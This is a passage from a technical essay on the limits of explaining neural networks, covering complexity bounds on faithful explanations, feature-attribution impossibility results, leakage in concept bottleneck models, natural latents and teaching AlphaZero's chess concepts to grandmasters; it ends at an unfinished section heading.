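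This shows that the theorem has some force, but the explanation in the example is still no longer than the answer. Grünwald and Vitányi discuss the same example and explain the gap. For any computable distribution, the average complexity exceeds the entropy by at most the complexity of the distribution, plus a constant. The theorem can therefore require a long explanation only if the correct probabilities take many bits to describe, as they do in a world with many facts that no short rule generates.

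### A thousand questions with random answers

Suppose there are 1,000 questions, each with a fixed answer of 20 random bits, and a model has memorised all of them, so its log-perplexity is zero. Nearly all the answers have a complexity of about 20 bits, so the theorem requires an explanation of about 20 bits for a typical question. The logarithmic term reduces this bound to 13 bits, or two characters of plain text. The constant could reduce it to zero, since it includes three times the length of the interpretation program.

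Suzuki and Wang say that their result also covers a single explanation of the whole model, because such an explanation must be at least as long as the explanation for any one question. In this example, that again gives a lower bound of only about 20 bits. The counting argument for random tables gives a lower bound of about 20,000 bits for nearly every possible table of answers.

The theorem gives the same figure if one treats all 1,000 questions as a single input and the full list of answers as the output. Apart from smaller terms, this gives

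Σ −log₂ Q(yᵢ|xᵢ) + b ≥ C(y₁, …, y₁₀₀₀ | x₁, …, x₁₀₀₀) ≈ 20,000.

The log-perplexity is now summed over the questions, while the explanation is counted only once. If the model has learned only the first 600 answers and guesses the rest, its total log-perplexity is 400 × 20 = 8,000 bits, and its explanation must be at least about 12,000 bits long. Each additional answer it learns lowers the log-perplexity by 20 bits and lengthens the explanation by 20. Suzuki and Wang describe this tradeoff, which is much stronger for a list of questions than for a single one.

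Real models also store many facts of this kind. A date of birth takes about 15 bits if the dates are spread evenly over a century, so a complete explanation of a model that stores a million of them needs about 15 million bits for the dates alone. The mechanism could still be simple. "It looks up the person's date of birth" might describe it accurately, omitting only the dates.

An explanation has to supply only the facts its reader lacks. If the interpretation program already contains the table of 1,000 answers, "it always answers correctly" is a completely faithful explanation. The theorem still holds, because its constant grows with the size of the interpretation program, but it no longer requires the explanation to be long.

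Suzuki and Wang say there is little hope of computing their measure of the real environment's complexity in practice, and offer a hypothesis instead. Programs couldn't generate text well until large language models arrived, which is some evidence, though not proof, that no short program can do it.

### Partial explanations and weaker models

Suzuki and Wang state that their result covers only complete faithfulness and ignores running time, as ordinary Kolmogorov complexity does. Ignoring running time makes the theorem weaker than it could be, because the shortest explanation that somebody could decode in a reasonable time is at least as long as the shortest explanation overall.

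The inequality also applies to an incomplete explanation if it specifies probabilities that differ from the model's, because it is then a completely faithful explanation of a different model. In the example with 1,000 questions, someone who uses a 5,000-bit explanation to predict the answers will have a total log-perplexity of at least about 15,000 bits. The explanation could, for instance, list 250 answers and leave the other 750 open. A short explanation of a good model in a complex world therefore has to predict the world worse than the model does.

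For most uses, Suzuki and Wang recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application. If the application can tolerate worse performance, a developer can instead use a simpler surrogate model that has a short and complete explanation. They conclude that AI governance should assume explanations will always be incomplete. That is reasonable for large models that store many facts, but it leaves open how serious the omissions are. For example, a regulator may only need to know that the model never uses the applicant's postcode, even though this is a very incomplete explanation of the model.

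### Limits on feature attribution

Earlier impossibility theorems address a separate question for particular methods, which is whether a partial explanation answers what somebody wants to know. Feature attribution methods give each feature of an input a number that is supposed to show how much it contributed to the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the numbers add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a set of baseline inputs. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's number depends only on its own function. Two of the most popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, have both properties.

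Suppose a loan model uses only income, and the baseline is an applicant with no income, who gets a score of 0. If another applicant gets a score of 1, a complete method must attribute 1 − 0 = 1 to income. The attribution is the same whether the score is still rising at that applicant's income or has peaked and started to fall, so the applicant can't tell from it whether earning more would help.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the same problem affects every complete and linear method if the possible models include simple piecewise linear functions. For any behaviour near an input and any attribution, some model has both, because changing the model far from the input changes the attribution without affecting the behaviour nearby. If somebody uses the attribution to decide between two behaviours, their worst-case rates of deciding correctly for each add up to at most 1, which is no better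 than guessing.

A worst-case result might not apply to typical models, so the researchers also tested average cases. For a family of simple curves with one random coefficient, the sign of the attribution was wrong between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions showed which way to change a feature, or whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance. Simpler methods, such as taking the gradient (the model's slope at the input), sometimes did better on tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images. They recommend changing the feature and rerunning the model as many times as necessary.

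The attributions fail because they measure the wrong thing, not because the explanations are too long. The models in the proof can be very simple, with short and complete explanations. Suzuki and Wang's theorem covers any kind of complete explanation, while this theorem covers partial explanations from one family of methods. A partial explanation is therefore not guaranteed to be useful.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that standard attributions fail even for extremely simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that scoring groups of features can avoid the problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof relies on the fact that equally good models can use the features differently. For example, if two features are nearly interchangeable, one model may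 rely on the first and another on the second, so a faithful ranking has to change between models.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, study several kinds of explanation for single decisions. They start with all the models a user considers possible and remove those that conflict with the decision. The explanation is informative if it narrows down the predictions the remaining models could make on a random sample of other inputs. A gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because the slope at one point doesn't restrict what the function does even a short distance away. It becomes informative if the user knows that the model's slope and curvature are small everywhere. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for shallow ones. Giving the user several explanations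 doesn't remove the problem.

Günther and colleagues conjecture that a model can have useful explanations of this kind for all its decisions only if the model is already simple, and they prove one version of this for tabular data. They suggest publishing information about the model's robustness alongside each explanation. For example, a guarantee that the output changes slowly would let the user draw conclusions about similar inputs, but the developer can give this guarantee only if the output does change slowly.

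## Accuracy lost when a model must answer through human concepts

A developer can build an explanation into a model from the start instead of explaining the model once it is finished. A concept bottleneck model first estimates a list of human concepts and then predicts its answer from that list. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) describes one that identifies birds. The first part scores a photograph on 112 properties, such as "black wings" or "curved beak". The second part computes a weighted sum of these scores for each of 200 species and picks the species with the highest sum. If a birdwatcher notices that the model got the wing colour wrong, they can correct that score, and the second part recomputes the answer.

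When Koh and colleagues trained the two parts separately, the model misidentified 24.0% of the birds. Joint training, which minimises a weighted sum of concept errors and species errors, reduced this to 19.9%. An ordinary network misidentified 17.5%. On knee x-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. A model that graded arthritis from ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, had a root-mean-square error of 0.42 grades, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network. Radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grade, so the list leaves out little relevant information, whereas nobody defines a bird species by those 112 properties.

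### From missing bits to errors

Let Y be the correct answer, C the true values of the concepts and Ŷ the model's answer. If the model knows nothing about the input except C, the data processing inequality gives I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(Y; C), so somebody who sees Ŷ is at least as uncertain about Y as somebody who sees C. Fano's inequality converts this uncertainty into an error rate. Suppose there are K possible answers and the model is wrong with probability p. Somebody who has Ŷ can recover Y by learning whether Ŷ is wrong, which takes at most h(p) bits, and, if it is, which of the other K − 1 answers is right, which takes at most log₂(K − 1) bits. Therefore

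H(Y|C) ≤ H(Y|Ŷ) ≤ h(p) + p log₂(K − 1).

Suppose a model must identify birds from 16 equally likely species. Naming a species takes 4 bits, but the concepts carry only 3. With one bit missing, Fano's inequality requires the error rate p to satisfy h(p) + 3.91p ≥ 1, where h is the binary entropy, so the model gets at least 12% of the birds wrong.

The error rate is as low as 12% only if the concepts always make one species 88% likely and the other 15 split the remaining 12% equally. If the concepts only sort the species into eight pairs, they also carry 3 bits, but the model has to guess between two species every time and is wrong half the time. If they identify the species in three quarters of the photographs and reveal nothing in the rest, the average loss is again 1 bit and the error rate is 23%. No concepts that lose 1 bit can do worse than the pairs, because Hellman and Raviv proved in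 1970 that the error rate of the best guess is at most half the number of missing bits.

Adding concepts can raise this ceiling on accuracy if they distinguish species that the existing concepts don't, but more training data or a bigger network cannot.

### How concept scores pass the ceiling

The ceiling assumes that the second part of the model receives only the true values of the concepts. In practice, it receives scores that the first part computed from the whole photograph. In the example with eight pairs, three yes-or-no concepts identify the pair. The model could score "curved beak" at 0.90 for one species in a curved-beaked pair and 0.95 for the other, and likewise at 0.05 and 0.10 for the two species in a straight-beaked pair. Every score is correct when rounded to yes or no, but the second part can use the small differences to tell the species apart, which reduces its error from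 50% to zero.

This is called leakage, and it means that a score of 0.95 no longer shows the model is surer of the beak's shape than it is at 0.90. Corrections also become unreliable, because a birdwatcher who changes the score to exactly 1 erases the hidden bit, which may change the predicted species for reasons unrelated to beaks. Joint training encourages such codes because they greatly reduce the species error while hardly affecting the concept error.

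Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, measure leakage as the information that the scores Ĉ add about the answer for somebody who already knows the true concepts,

I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|Ĉ, C),

which is 1 bit in the example. They estimate the two terms by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the concepts and scores together. They tested this on artificial data with five classes, 50 or 200 concepts and 30 levels of leakage. The estimates generally fell as the true leakage fell, most reliably when the classifiers were boosted decision trees. Random forests often gave negative values, which are impossible for the true quantity. The study includes no natural data.

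Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, examine one concept at a time. Their main score is

max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ; Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y)] / H(Y)),

the extra information that a concept's score carries about the answer, as a share of the answer's entropy. In the example, the beak score carries 2 bits about the species and the true concept carries 1, so the leakage for that concept is 1/4. A second measure covers the extra information that concept scores carry about one another.

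The researchers checked both measures against the harm that leakage does to corrections. In one test on artificial 3D scenes, two models predicted every concept and every answer correctly, so ordinary accuracy figures could not distinguish them. When the researchers replaced all the scores with the true concept values, one model lost no accuracy, while the other's fell to 67 percentage points below that of a predictor trained on the true values. Across eight test settings, including birds and skin lesions, the main leakage score's correlation with this kind of loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, compared with −0.06 to 0.82 for an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score. Removing concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.

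Both of Parisini and colleagues' measures can miss information that only a combination of scores reveals, as in the parity code. Makonnen and colleagues' measure would detect it, but that measure is always zero when the true concepts already identify the answer, however much other information the scores contain. This happens with the usual labels for the bird photographs, which give every picture of a species the same list of concepts.

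### Adding the missing constraint

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) trace leakage to the training objective in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*. The objective rewards information about the concept in each score but doesn't penalise any other information, so a score could in principle encode the whole photograph. They add a penalty on I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ), the information that score Zⱼ holds about the input X beyond its concept Cⱼ. This is the minimality condition that Almudévar and Ortega proposed for dependent concepts. In practice, for a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls the score towards +3 when the concept holds and −3 when it doesn't, and random noise obscures small deviations from those values.

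To test this, they left some relevant properties off the concept list and measured how much of those properties' entropy the scores accounted for beyond what the listed concepts did. The table compares an ordinary bottleneck model with one trained under the strongest penalty.

| Dataset and task | Leaked share, ordinary | Leaked share, penalised | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
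| MPI3D, object shape | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D, object shape | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10, type of object | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB, bird species | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2, type of animal | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

In the two artificial datasets, the listed concepts contain little information about an object's shape, so the ordinary model's near-perfect accuracy came mostly from leakage. The remedy was much less effective on CIFAR-10, where it lowered accuracy by three points and removed almost none of the leakage. On the bird dataset, a weaker penalty did not reduce accuracy and made concept corrections more effective. Ordinary bottleneck models sometimes got worse as the researchers corrected more concepts.

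In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (February 2026) penalise all the information that the concept scores hold about the input. This penalty is less selective, since it also discourages the information a score needs to represent its own concept. Yet accuracy on the birds rose in every type of bottleneck model they tried. A standard jointly trained model improved from 70.8% to 72.7%, and the best result was 77.8%. Results on animals were mixed, with gains and losses of about a percentage point or less.

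On the birds, the jointly trained model's leakage, as measured by the Oracle Impurity Score, fell from 4.7 to 2.0. This drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because Parisini and colleagues found that the score is well above zero even for models that should have no leakage. It is also unclear what caused the gains. Galliamov and colleagues expected the penalty to reduce how much information the models held about the input, but in some cases the ordinary models held less than the penalised ones.

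### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

The CUB bird photographs are the standard test for these models. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, October 2026) examined what the reported accuracies mean. The dataset originally recorded which properties one annotator saw in each photograph. Koh and colleagues replaced these records with a majority vote for each species to reduce noise. As a result, a photograph that shows only a bird's head is still labelled with a leg colour. The two sets of labels disagree on 18% of the entries.

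The maximum accuracy depends heavily on which labels are used. Each species has a different species-level list, so these lists identify the species perfectly. Using the original labels, the best classifier that Saralajew and colleagues trained identified only 37.5% of the birds, whereas published bottleneck models exceed 70%. The researchers stress that 37.5% is not a strict upper limit, because the annotators made mistakes and a picture can show degrees of a property that a yes-or-no label omits. A better classifier might also identify more birds from the same labels.

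One source of the extra accuracy is a bypass in concept embedding models, a popular variant that gives each concept a vector of numbers as well as the score shown to the user. With the original labels, such a model identified 67.5% of the birds. A linear classifier given only the displayed scores identified 52.2%, and 38.8% when the scores were rounded to yes or no.

The larger source of extra information about the species was the rest of the image. Saralajew and colleagues trained models on the species-level labels and tested how well a linear classifier could identify the species from the concept scores. Accuracy was 72% when the network could use the whole image for each score, 43% when each score had to come from a single patch 33 pixels wide, and 16% with 9-pixel patches. Part of the decline occurred because small patches also made the concepts themselves harder to recognise. Nor did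 the patches ensure that each score came from the relevant part of the bird. The model with 33-pixel patches based many of its wing, body and tail scores on the head, which is a good clue to the species.

Rounding the scores doesn't prevent this kind of leakage. If a network recognises a crow and then fills in "black wings" because crows have them, the entry is a definite yes, but it isn't based on the wings in the image. Blurring the relevant body part lowered a concept embedding model's scores, which range from 0 to 1, by only 0.03 on average, and changed its choice of species in 19% of cases.

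Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), who also led the work that introduced concept embedding models, argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some leakage is worth keeping. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. With an incomplete list, a model without leakage must be inaccurate. The paper proposes training models to answer well after a user has corrected all the concepts, and reports that models trained this way can benefit from leakage while remaining accurate and correctable.

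This is a good argument about usefulness, and Saralajew and colleagues accept that leakage can be harmless, but it is less convincing about explanation. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that an incomplete list of concepts cannot fully explain a model's predictions, even without leakage. But if a model computes its answer from yes-or-no concepts alone, a user can reconstruct that answer from the list, even when the answer is wrong. In an example from Parisini and colleagues, a model recommends cancer treatment from concepts visible in a biopsy, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If the model's score for tumour grade also encodes information about spread, a doctor who corrects the grade unknowingly changes that information too.

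### Explaining an answer by a series of questions

A person may not want to read 112 scores to understand one prediction. Information pursuit, which Geman and Jedynak introduced in 1996, selects questions about one concept at a time. At each step it chooses the question whose answer is expected to carry the most information about Y, given the answers so far, and it stops when the model's confidence is high enough. The questions and answers serve as the explanation.

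Always identifying Y from yes-or-no answers takes at least H(Y) questions on average. Each possible series of answers works as a binary code word for Y, and by Shannon's coding theorem the average code word is at least H(Y) bits long. Identifying one of 16 equally likely species therefore takes at least 4 questions on average, and identifying one of 200 takes at least 7.6. *Interpretable by Design* (Chattopadhyay, Slocum and colleagues, 2022) proves that information pursuit needs at most one question more than H(Y) if it may ask any yes-or-no question about Y, including ones that explain nothing, such as "Is it one of these 100 species?" It gives no such guarantee for a fixed list of meaningful questions.

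In the experiments, the method used far more questions than the minimum. For birds, it chose from 312 yes-or-no questions, asked 14.7 on average and was right 76.7% of the time. By Fano's inequality, this accuracy requires at least 5.1 bits of information, and therefore at least 5.1 questions on average. For news headlines, the method asked whether particular words were present and needed 199 questions to choose among ten topics, although identifying the topic takes at most 3.3 bits. A headline contains about nine of the 1,000 words on the list, so an average question yields at most 0.07 bits.

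Chattopadhyay and colleagues also compared the accuracy with that of two unrestricted networks, one that received the answers to all the questions and one that received the original input.

| Task | Information pursuit | Network given all the answers | Network given the original input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 96.8% | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| Birds | 76.7% | 76.3% | 82.7% |
| News headlines | 71.2% | 71.5% | 86.5% |

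For birds and headlines, almost all the accuracy loss comes from replacing the input with answers to a fixed list of questions. A list of a headline's words, for example, omits their order. Using only a short selection of those answers to explain the decision lowers accuracy very little further. The bird result has the same weakness as the bottleneck models, because a network trained on species-level labels supplied the answers.

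The method also takes a lot of computation to run. *Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Predictions* (2023) notes that a joint model of all the answers and labels is hard to learn when there are many questions, and that choosing each question requires repeated sampling from that model.

### The dispute over whether interpretability costs accuracy

Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls the tradeoff between accuracy and interpretability a myth. The main evidence comes from tabular data with meaningful variables. On criminal records from Broward County, Florida, three short rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary scoring tool that US courts use.

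Rudin argues that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well, and that a large enough collection of good models is likely to include a simple one. Semenova, Rudin and Parr developed this argument in 2022 and tested it on public datasets, mostly tabular. Later work by the same group found that noisy outcomes make the collection of good models larger. This fits the case of rearrest, which is noisy because it depends on many things that no record contains.

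*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020), a theoretical paper with no large experiments, explains when requiring interpretability should reduce accuracy and when it should improve it. The paper treats interpretability as a restriction to a subset of the possible models. The restriction can exclude the most accurate model, but it also makes the best remaining one easier to find from limited data. Suppose the best possible model is wrong 10% of the time and the best interpretable one 12%. If a small training set adds 5 points of error to the unrestricted search and 1 point to the restricted one, the interpretable model has the lower error, 13% compared with 15%. With unlimited data, the interpretable model's error is 2 points higher.

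In the x-ray experiments of Koh and colleagues, bottleneck models matched the ordinary network's accuracy with far fewer training examples, which fits this account. More data cannot raise the limit that the concepts themselves place on accuracy.

The two sides are also partly discussing different restrictions. Age and prior offences are already human concepts, so a simple rule can use them directly. A bottleneck model for photographs must first turn pixels into concepts, and it loses whatever the concepts omit. Rudin's evidence therefore doesn't show that a short list of concepts can replace an image, and the bird results don't show that courts need complex models.

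In recent tests on photographs, the effect on accuracy varied by task. The best bottleneck model of Galliamov and colleagues scored 87.9% on aPY, a set of pictures of objects and animals, compared with 86.6% for an unrestricted network. It scored lower than the unrestricted network on the animals of AwA2, 88.6% to 89.3%, and on the birds, 77.8% to 91.9%. These figures probably understate the accuracy lost by answering from the named concepts alone, because the penalty reduced leakage without eliminating it.

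## When a network's concepts can be translated into human ones

A concept bottleneck restricts a model to concepts that people have already named, but an unrestricted network may rely on distinctions that nobody has a word for. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* describes a network trained on 84,743 photographs of the back of the eye. Given a photograph of a man's eye and one of a woman's, the network distinguishes them correctly 93% of the time. Eye specialists do no better than chance, according to *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*. Sex is a familiar concept, but people have no name for whatever reveals it in the photographs. In photographs from an outside hospital, the network classified 85% of healthy eyes correctly, but only 69% of eyes with disease in the fovea, the centre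 of the retina. The lower accuracy suggests that the network relies on the fovea, but doesn't show what it detects there. It may be combining many faint cues instead of using one concept.

The limits on explanation length apply to a reader whose language is fixed. Going beyond them requires asking which of a network's concepts match ones people already have, and whether people can learn the rest.

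### Naming coordinates by turning knobs

In *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) describe matching as a name transfer game. A person has a set of knobs, each controlling one human concept in the input, such as an object's colour or size, and can turn the knobs while watching the network's coordinates. If a coordinate responds only to the size knob, the person can call it "size".

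They call a representation aligned if every human concept in the game has at least one coordinate and each coordinate Mⱼ has the form

Mⱼ = μⱼ(G, Nⱼ),

where G is the value of a single concept and Nⱼ is independent noise. Two conditions apply:

- While G stays fixed, changing the other concepts has no effect on Mⱼ.
- As G increases, the average value of Mⱼ either always rises or always falls.

Marconato and colleagues prove that the first condition is equivalent to disentanglement, defined by what happens when somebody changes a concept. The second condition makes alignment stricter than disentanglement. Suppose size has ten levels and a coordinate gives each level its own value. There are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to do this with the same ten values. All of them are disentangled and carry the same information, but only two keep the levels in order. A person needs about 22 bits to learn an arbitrary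 matching, but only 1 bit to learn whether the values run up or down.

Correlated concepts are not a problem here, because the person can set each knob independently. In the plain code for "shows an outdoor scene" and "shows the sky", the coordinates have a total correlation of 0.53 bits, but each coordinate changes only with its own knob. The difference code fails because both knobs change its second coordinate.

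Some concepts also affect one another. Heating a piece of metal changes its colour, so it should change the network's colour coordinate as well as its temperature coordinate. Painting the metal should change only the colour coordinate. An aligned representation handles both cases correctly because each coordinate follows its own concept, and the effect of temperature on colour occurs in the metal itself.

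The same approach works for groups of concepts. A person may describe an object's position by its horizontal and vertical distance, while the network uses an angle and a radius that each depend on both distances. This mixing is harmless if the person can follow the conversion. Marconato and colleagues have no formal test for which conversions a person can follow, since this depends on the person's knowledge and mental capacity.

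Names that pass the game can still mislead someone who edits the network. Suppose the network's temperature and colour coordinates are both aligned, but it computes each separately from the picture. Raising the temperature coordinate directly then leaves the colour coordinate unchanged, although heating real metal would change both. To rule this out, the network's internal causal links must also match the person's.

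Marconato and colleagues also prove that an aligned representation has no leakage, which they measure by how well the coordinates predict a label that should depend only on other concepts. They argue that zero leakage means the coordinates hold no information about those other concepts, but this applies the data processing inequality in the wrong direction. For example, if the label depends only on whether an object is on the left or the right, a coordinate that records the object's height has zero leakage.

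Perfect alignment isn't always necessary, because people communicate well even when they understand words slightly differently, and only the concepts used in an explanation have to match. But in the game, people can name a coordinate only if someone already has a corresponding concept.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, look for concepts that two agents are bound to share, whatever else their models contain. A latent is a quantity that a model doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe, as temperature explains the readings of several thermometers. Suppose a person and a network make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but use different latents. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

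- Mediation: for somebody who knows Λ, the two parts carry no information about each other, so I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) = 0.
- Redundancy: each part alone determines Λ, so H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0.

The temperature of a gas in a closed container comes close to meeting both conditions. Any sizeable region of the gas reveals the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the exact motions of molecules in one region give almost no further information about those in a distant one.

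The main theorem is that if the person's latent Λ is redundant and the network's latent Λ′ mediates, then Λ is a function of Λ′. Because Λ is redundant, it can be computed from either X₁ or X₂ alone. Because Λ′ mediates, X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ′, so the two computed values of Λ are too. But those values are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of an exact copy of itself only if it has no uncertainty left, so Λ′ must determine Λ.

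The theorem degrades gracefully when the conditions hold only approximately:

H(Λ | Λ′) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ′) + H(Λ | X₁) + H(Λ | X₂).

If we know the network's latent, the remaining uncertainty about the person's latent is at most the mediation error plus the two redundancy errors, all measured in bits.

Redundancy is also necessary for a guarantee that covers every possible mediator. X₁ is itself a mediator, because X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known, so the network could use X₁ as its latent. The same is true of X₂. A latent that is computable from every mediator must therefore be computable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone.

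### Two observers and a biased coin

Suppose two observers each watch 1,000 flips of the same coin, whose bias (its probability of heads) could be anything from 0 to 1. Neither can learn the bias exactly, since an exact real number takes infinitely many bits, but each can estimate it with a typical error of at most 1.6 percentage points. Specifying which tenth of the range contains the bias takes log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. After the flips, each observer has about 0.31 bits of uncertainty left about the tenth, nearly all from coins whose bias is close to a boundary between tenths. By the theorem, any latent that fully mediates between the two sets of flips leaves at most 0.62 bits of uncertainty about the tenth.

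The tenth isn't quite a natural latent. Both sets of flips also indicate where within the tenth the bias lies, so they still share about 1 bit of information when the tenth is known. Dividing the range into twentieths cuts this mediation error to about 0.4 bits, but raises each observer's uncertainty to about 0.64 bits. The exact bias has no mediation error, but no observer can recover it.

In a simpler case, Wentworth and Lorell ask only whether heads or tails came up more often in the first set. The second set leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this. The bias mediates perfectly, so by their general bound, knowing the bias leaves at most 2 × 0.058 = 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the answer. The first set determines its own majority exactly, so one of the two redundancy terms is zero and the bound falls to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty given the bias is about 0.04 bits.

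### Where the guarantee fails

An exact natural latent exists only if some fact can be read with certainty from either of two parts of the world, and the parts are independent given that fact. Many related things don't meet these conditions. "Outdoor scene" and "sky" match in 90% of pictures, but all four combinations occur, so no fact except a constant can be read exactly from each one alone. Using "outdoor scene" as the latent satisfies the independence condition (mediation), but knowing only whether there is sky leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether the scene is outdoors, almost half of the total.

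The theorem assumes that the network and people make the same predictions, which is harder to satisfy when the network outperforms people. The retinal network predicts something that eye specialists cannot, so the theorem doesn't apply to whatever it uses to do so. Translating a network's latent into human terms also requires the human latents to account for everything the two parts share, which is a demanding condition.

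Even when the guarantee holds, it only ensures that some function connects the two latents. The description of that function could be as long as the 19.5-million-bit table for the scrambled code. Wentworth and Lorell describe the result as translatability in principle and accept that the agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents. Their paper doesn't test the theorem on a neural network.

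They do think shared concepts are common in practice, because children learn words from a handful of examples and networks seem to contain many concepts people recognise. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines surpass people. They point to the Go program AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised experts and followed no pattern people had described.

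### When a new word pays

If people lack one of a network's concepts, someone can try to teach it to them. Ayonrinde (2025), in *Position*, argues that an explanation must be faithful, understandable and effectively communicated, and that current work on the inner workings of networks concentrates on faithfulness. He treats interpretability as communication in both directions and proposes "concept enrichment", which uses a network's representations to teach people useful new concepts. In one version, Pre-Explanation Learning, the teaching comes before the explanation, and in the other, Mechanistic Socratic Explanation, it is part of a dialogue. By contrast, the system in *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) sends information one way and doesn't require people to learn new concepts. An encoder compresses a model's activity into a short list of concepts, and a second network uses the list to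 answer questions about the model.

Hewitt and colleagues argue for coining new words for a network's concepts. They accept that a long enough description in existing words may convey any concept, but compare this to describing a house every time instead of saying "house". A word can also combine with others, as in "houseboat".

The saving is easy to calculate. Let D be the number of bits needed to teach the word, w the number needed to use it once, and L the number needed to describe the concept in existing words. After n uses, the new word has paid for itself if

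D + nw < nL, or n > D / (L − w).

With a vocabulary of 50,000 equally likely words, each word takes 15.6 bits. Replacing a 20-word description of a concept with one new word saves 19 words, or 297 bits, per use. If the description is enough to teach the concept, stating the new word and its definition takes 328 bits, so there is a net saving from the second use. If teaching takes 200 words, the net saving starts at the 11th use, and if it takes 2,000 words, at the 106th. For a new word that replaces only a five-word phrase and takes 200 words to teach, it starts at the 51st.

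This fits Hewitt and colleagues' advice to aim for a middle level of abstraction. A word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table would save a lot of description each time it was used but would rarely be needed, while a word as broad as "thing" is used constantly but conveys almost nothing.

New words don't avoid the limit in Suzuki and Wang's theorem, because the theorem's constant accounts for the program that interprets explanations, and that program must contain the words' definitions. New words shorten each explanation by moving information into definitions, which the reader learns once and can use to understand many explanations.

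### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

The best-known attempt to teach people a network's concepts involved AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) compared the lines of play AlphaZero preferred with ones it considered and rejected. For each concept, they looked for a direction in a layer's activity along which the preferred line scored higher than the rejected one at every step, or lower if the plan was to avoid something.

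They then filtered the candidates in two stages. The first kept a concept only if it could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of the concept's example positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second tested for novelty by requiring the direction to be easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human ones. This removed 27.1% of the remainder, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

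Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each studied three or four concepts. They tried to solve four puzzles per concept, then saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
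| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But the spread of these gains implies a standard error of at least 0.3, which puts the average at most about 2.8 standard errors above zero.

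In one practice puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. In AlphaZero's line, the bishop first went further along the same diagonal, provoking a pawn move, and then retreated to the natural square. The pawn move weakened the black king enough to make a later queen sacrifice work. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before the lesson and two of four after it.

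The experiment had no group of players who studied equally good but unrelated positions, so the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, although players at this level already do so routinely. Schut and colleagues made that comparison for the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned a concept faster from examples of that concept than from random ones. The scores may also understate what the grandmasters learned. According to the preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles and then chose a different one.

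The players never saw a name or definition for any concept. Schut and colleagues found the concepts hard to label without oversimplifying, and described one as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". The study is evidence that people can learn some of a network's concepts from examples, but it doesn't show whether anyone can put them into words.

### Labels that mean something else to the machine

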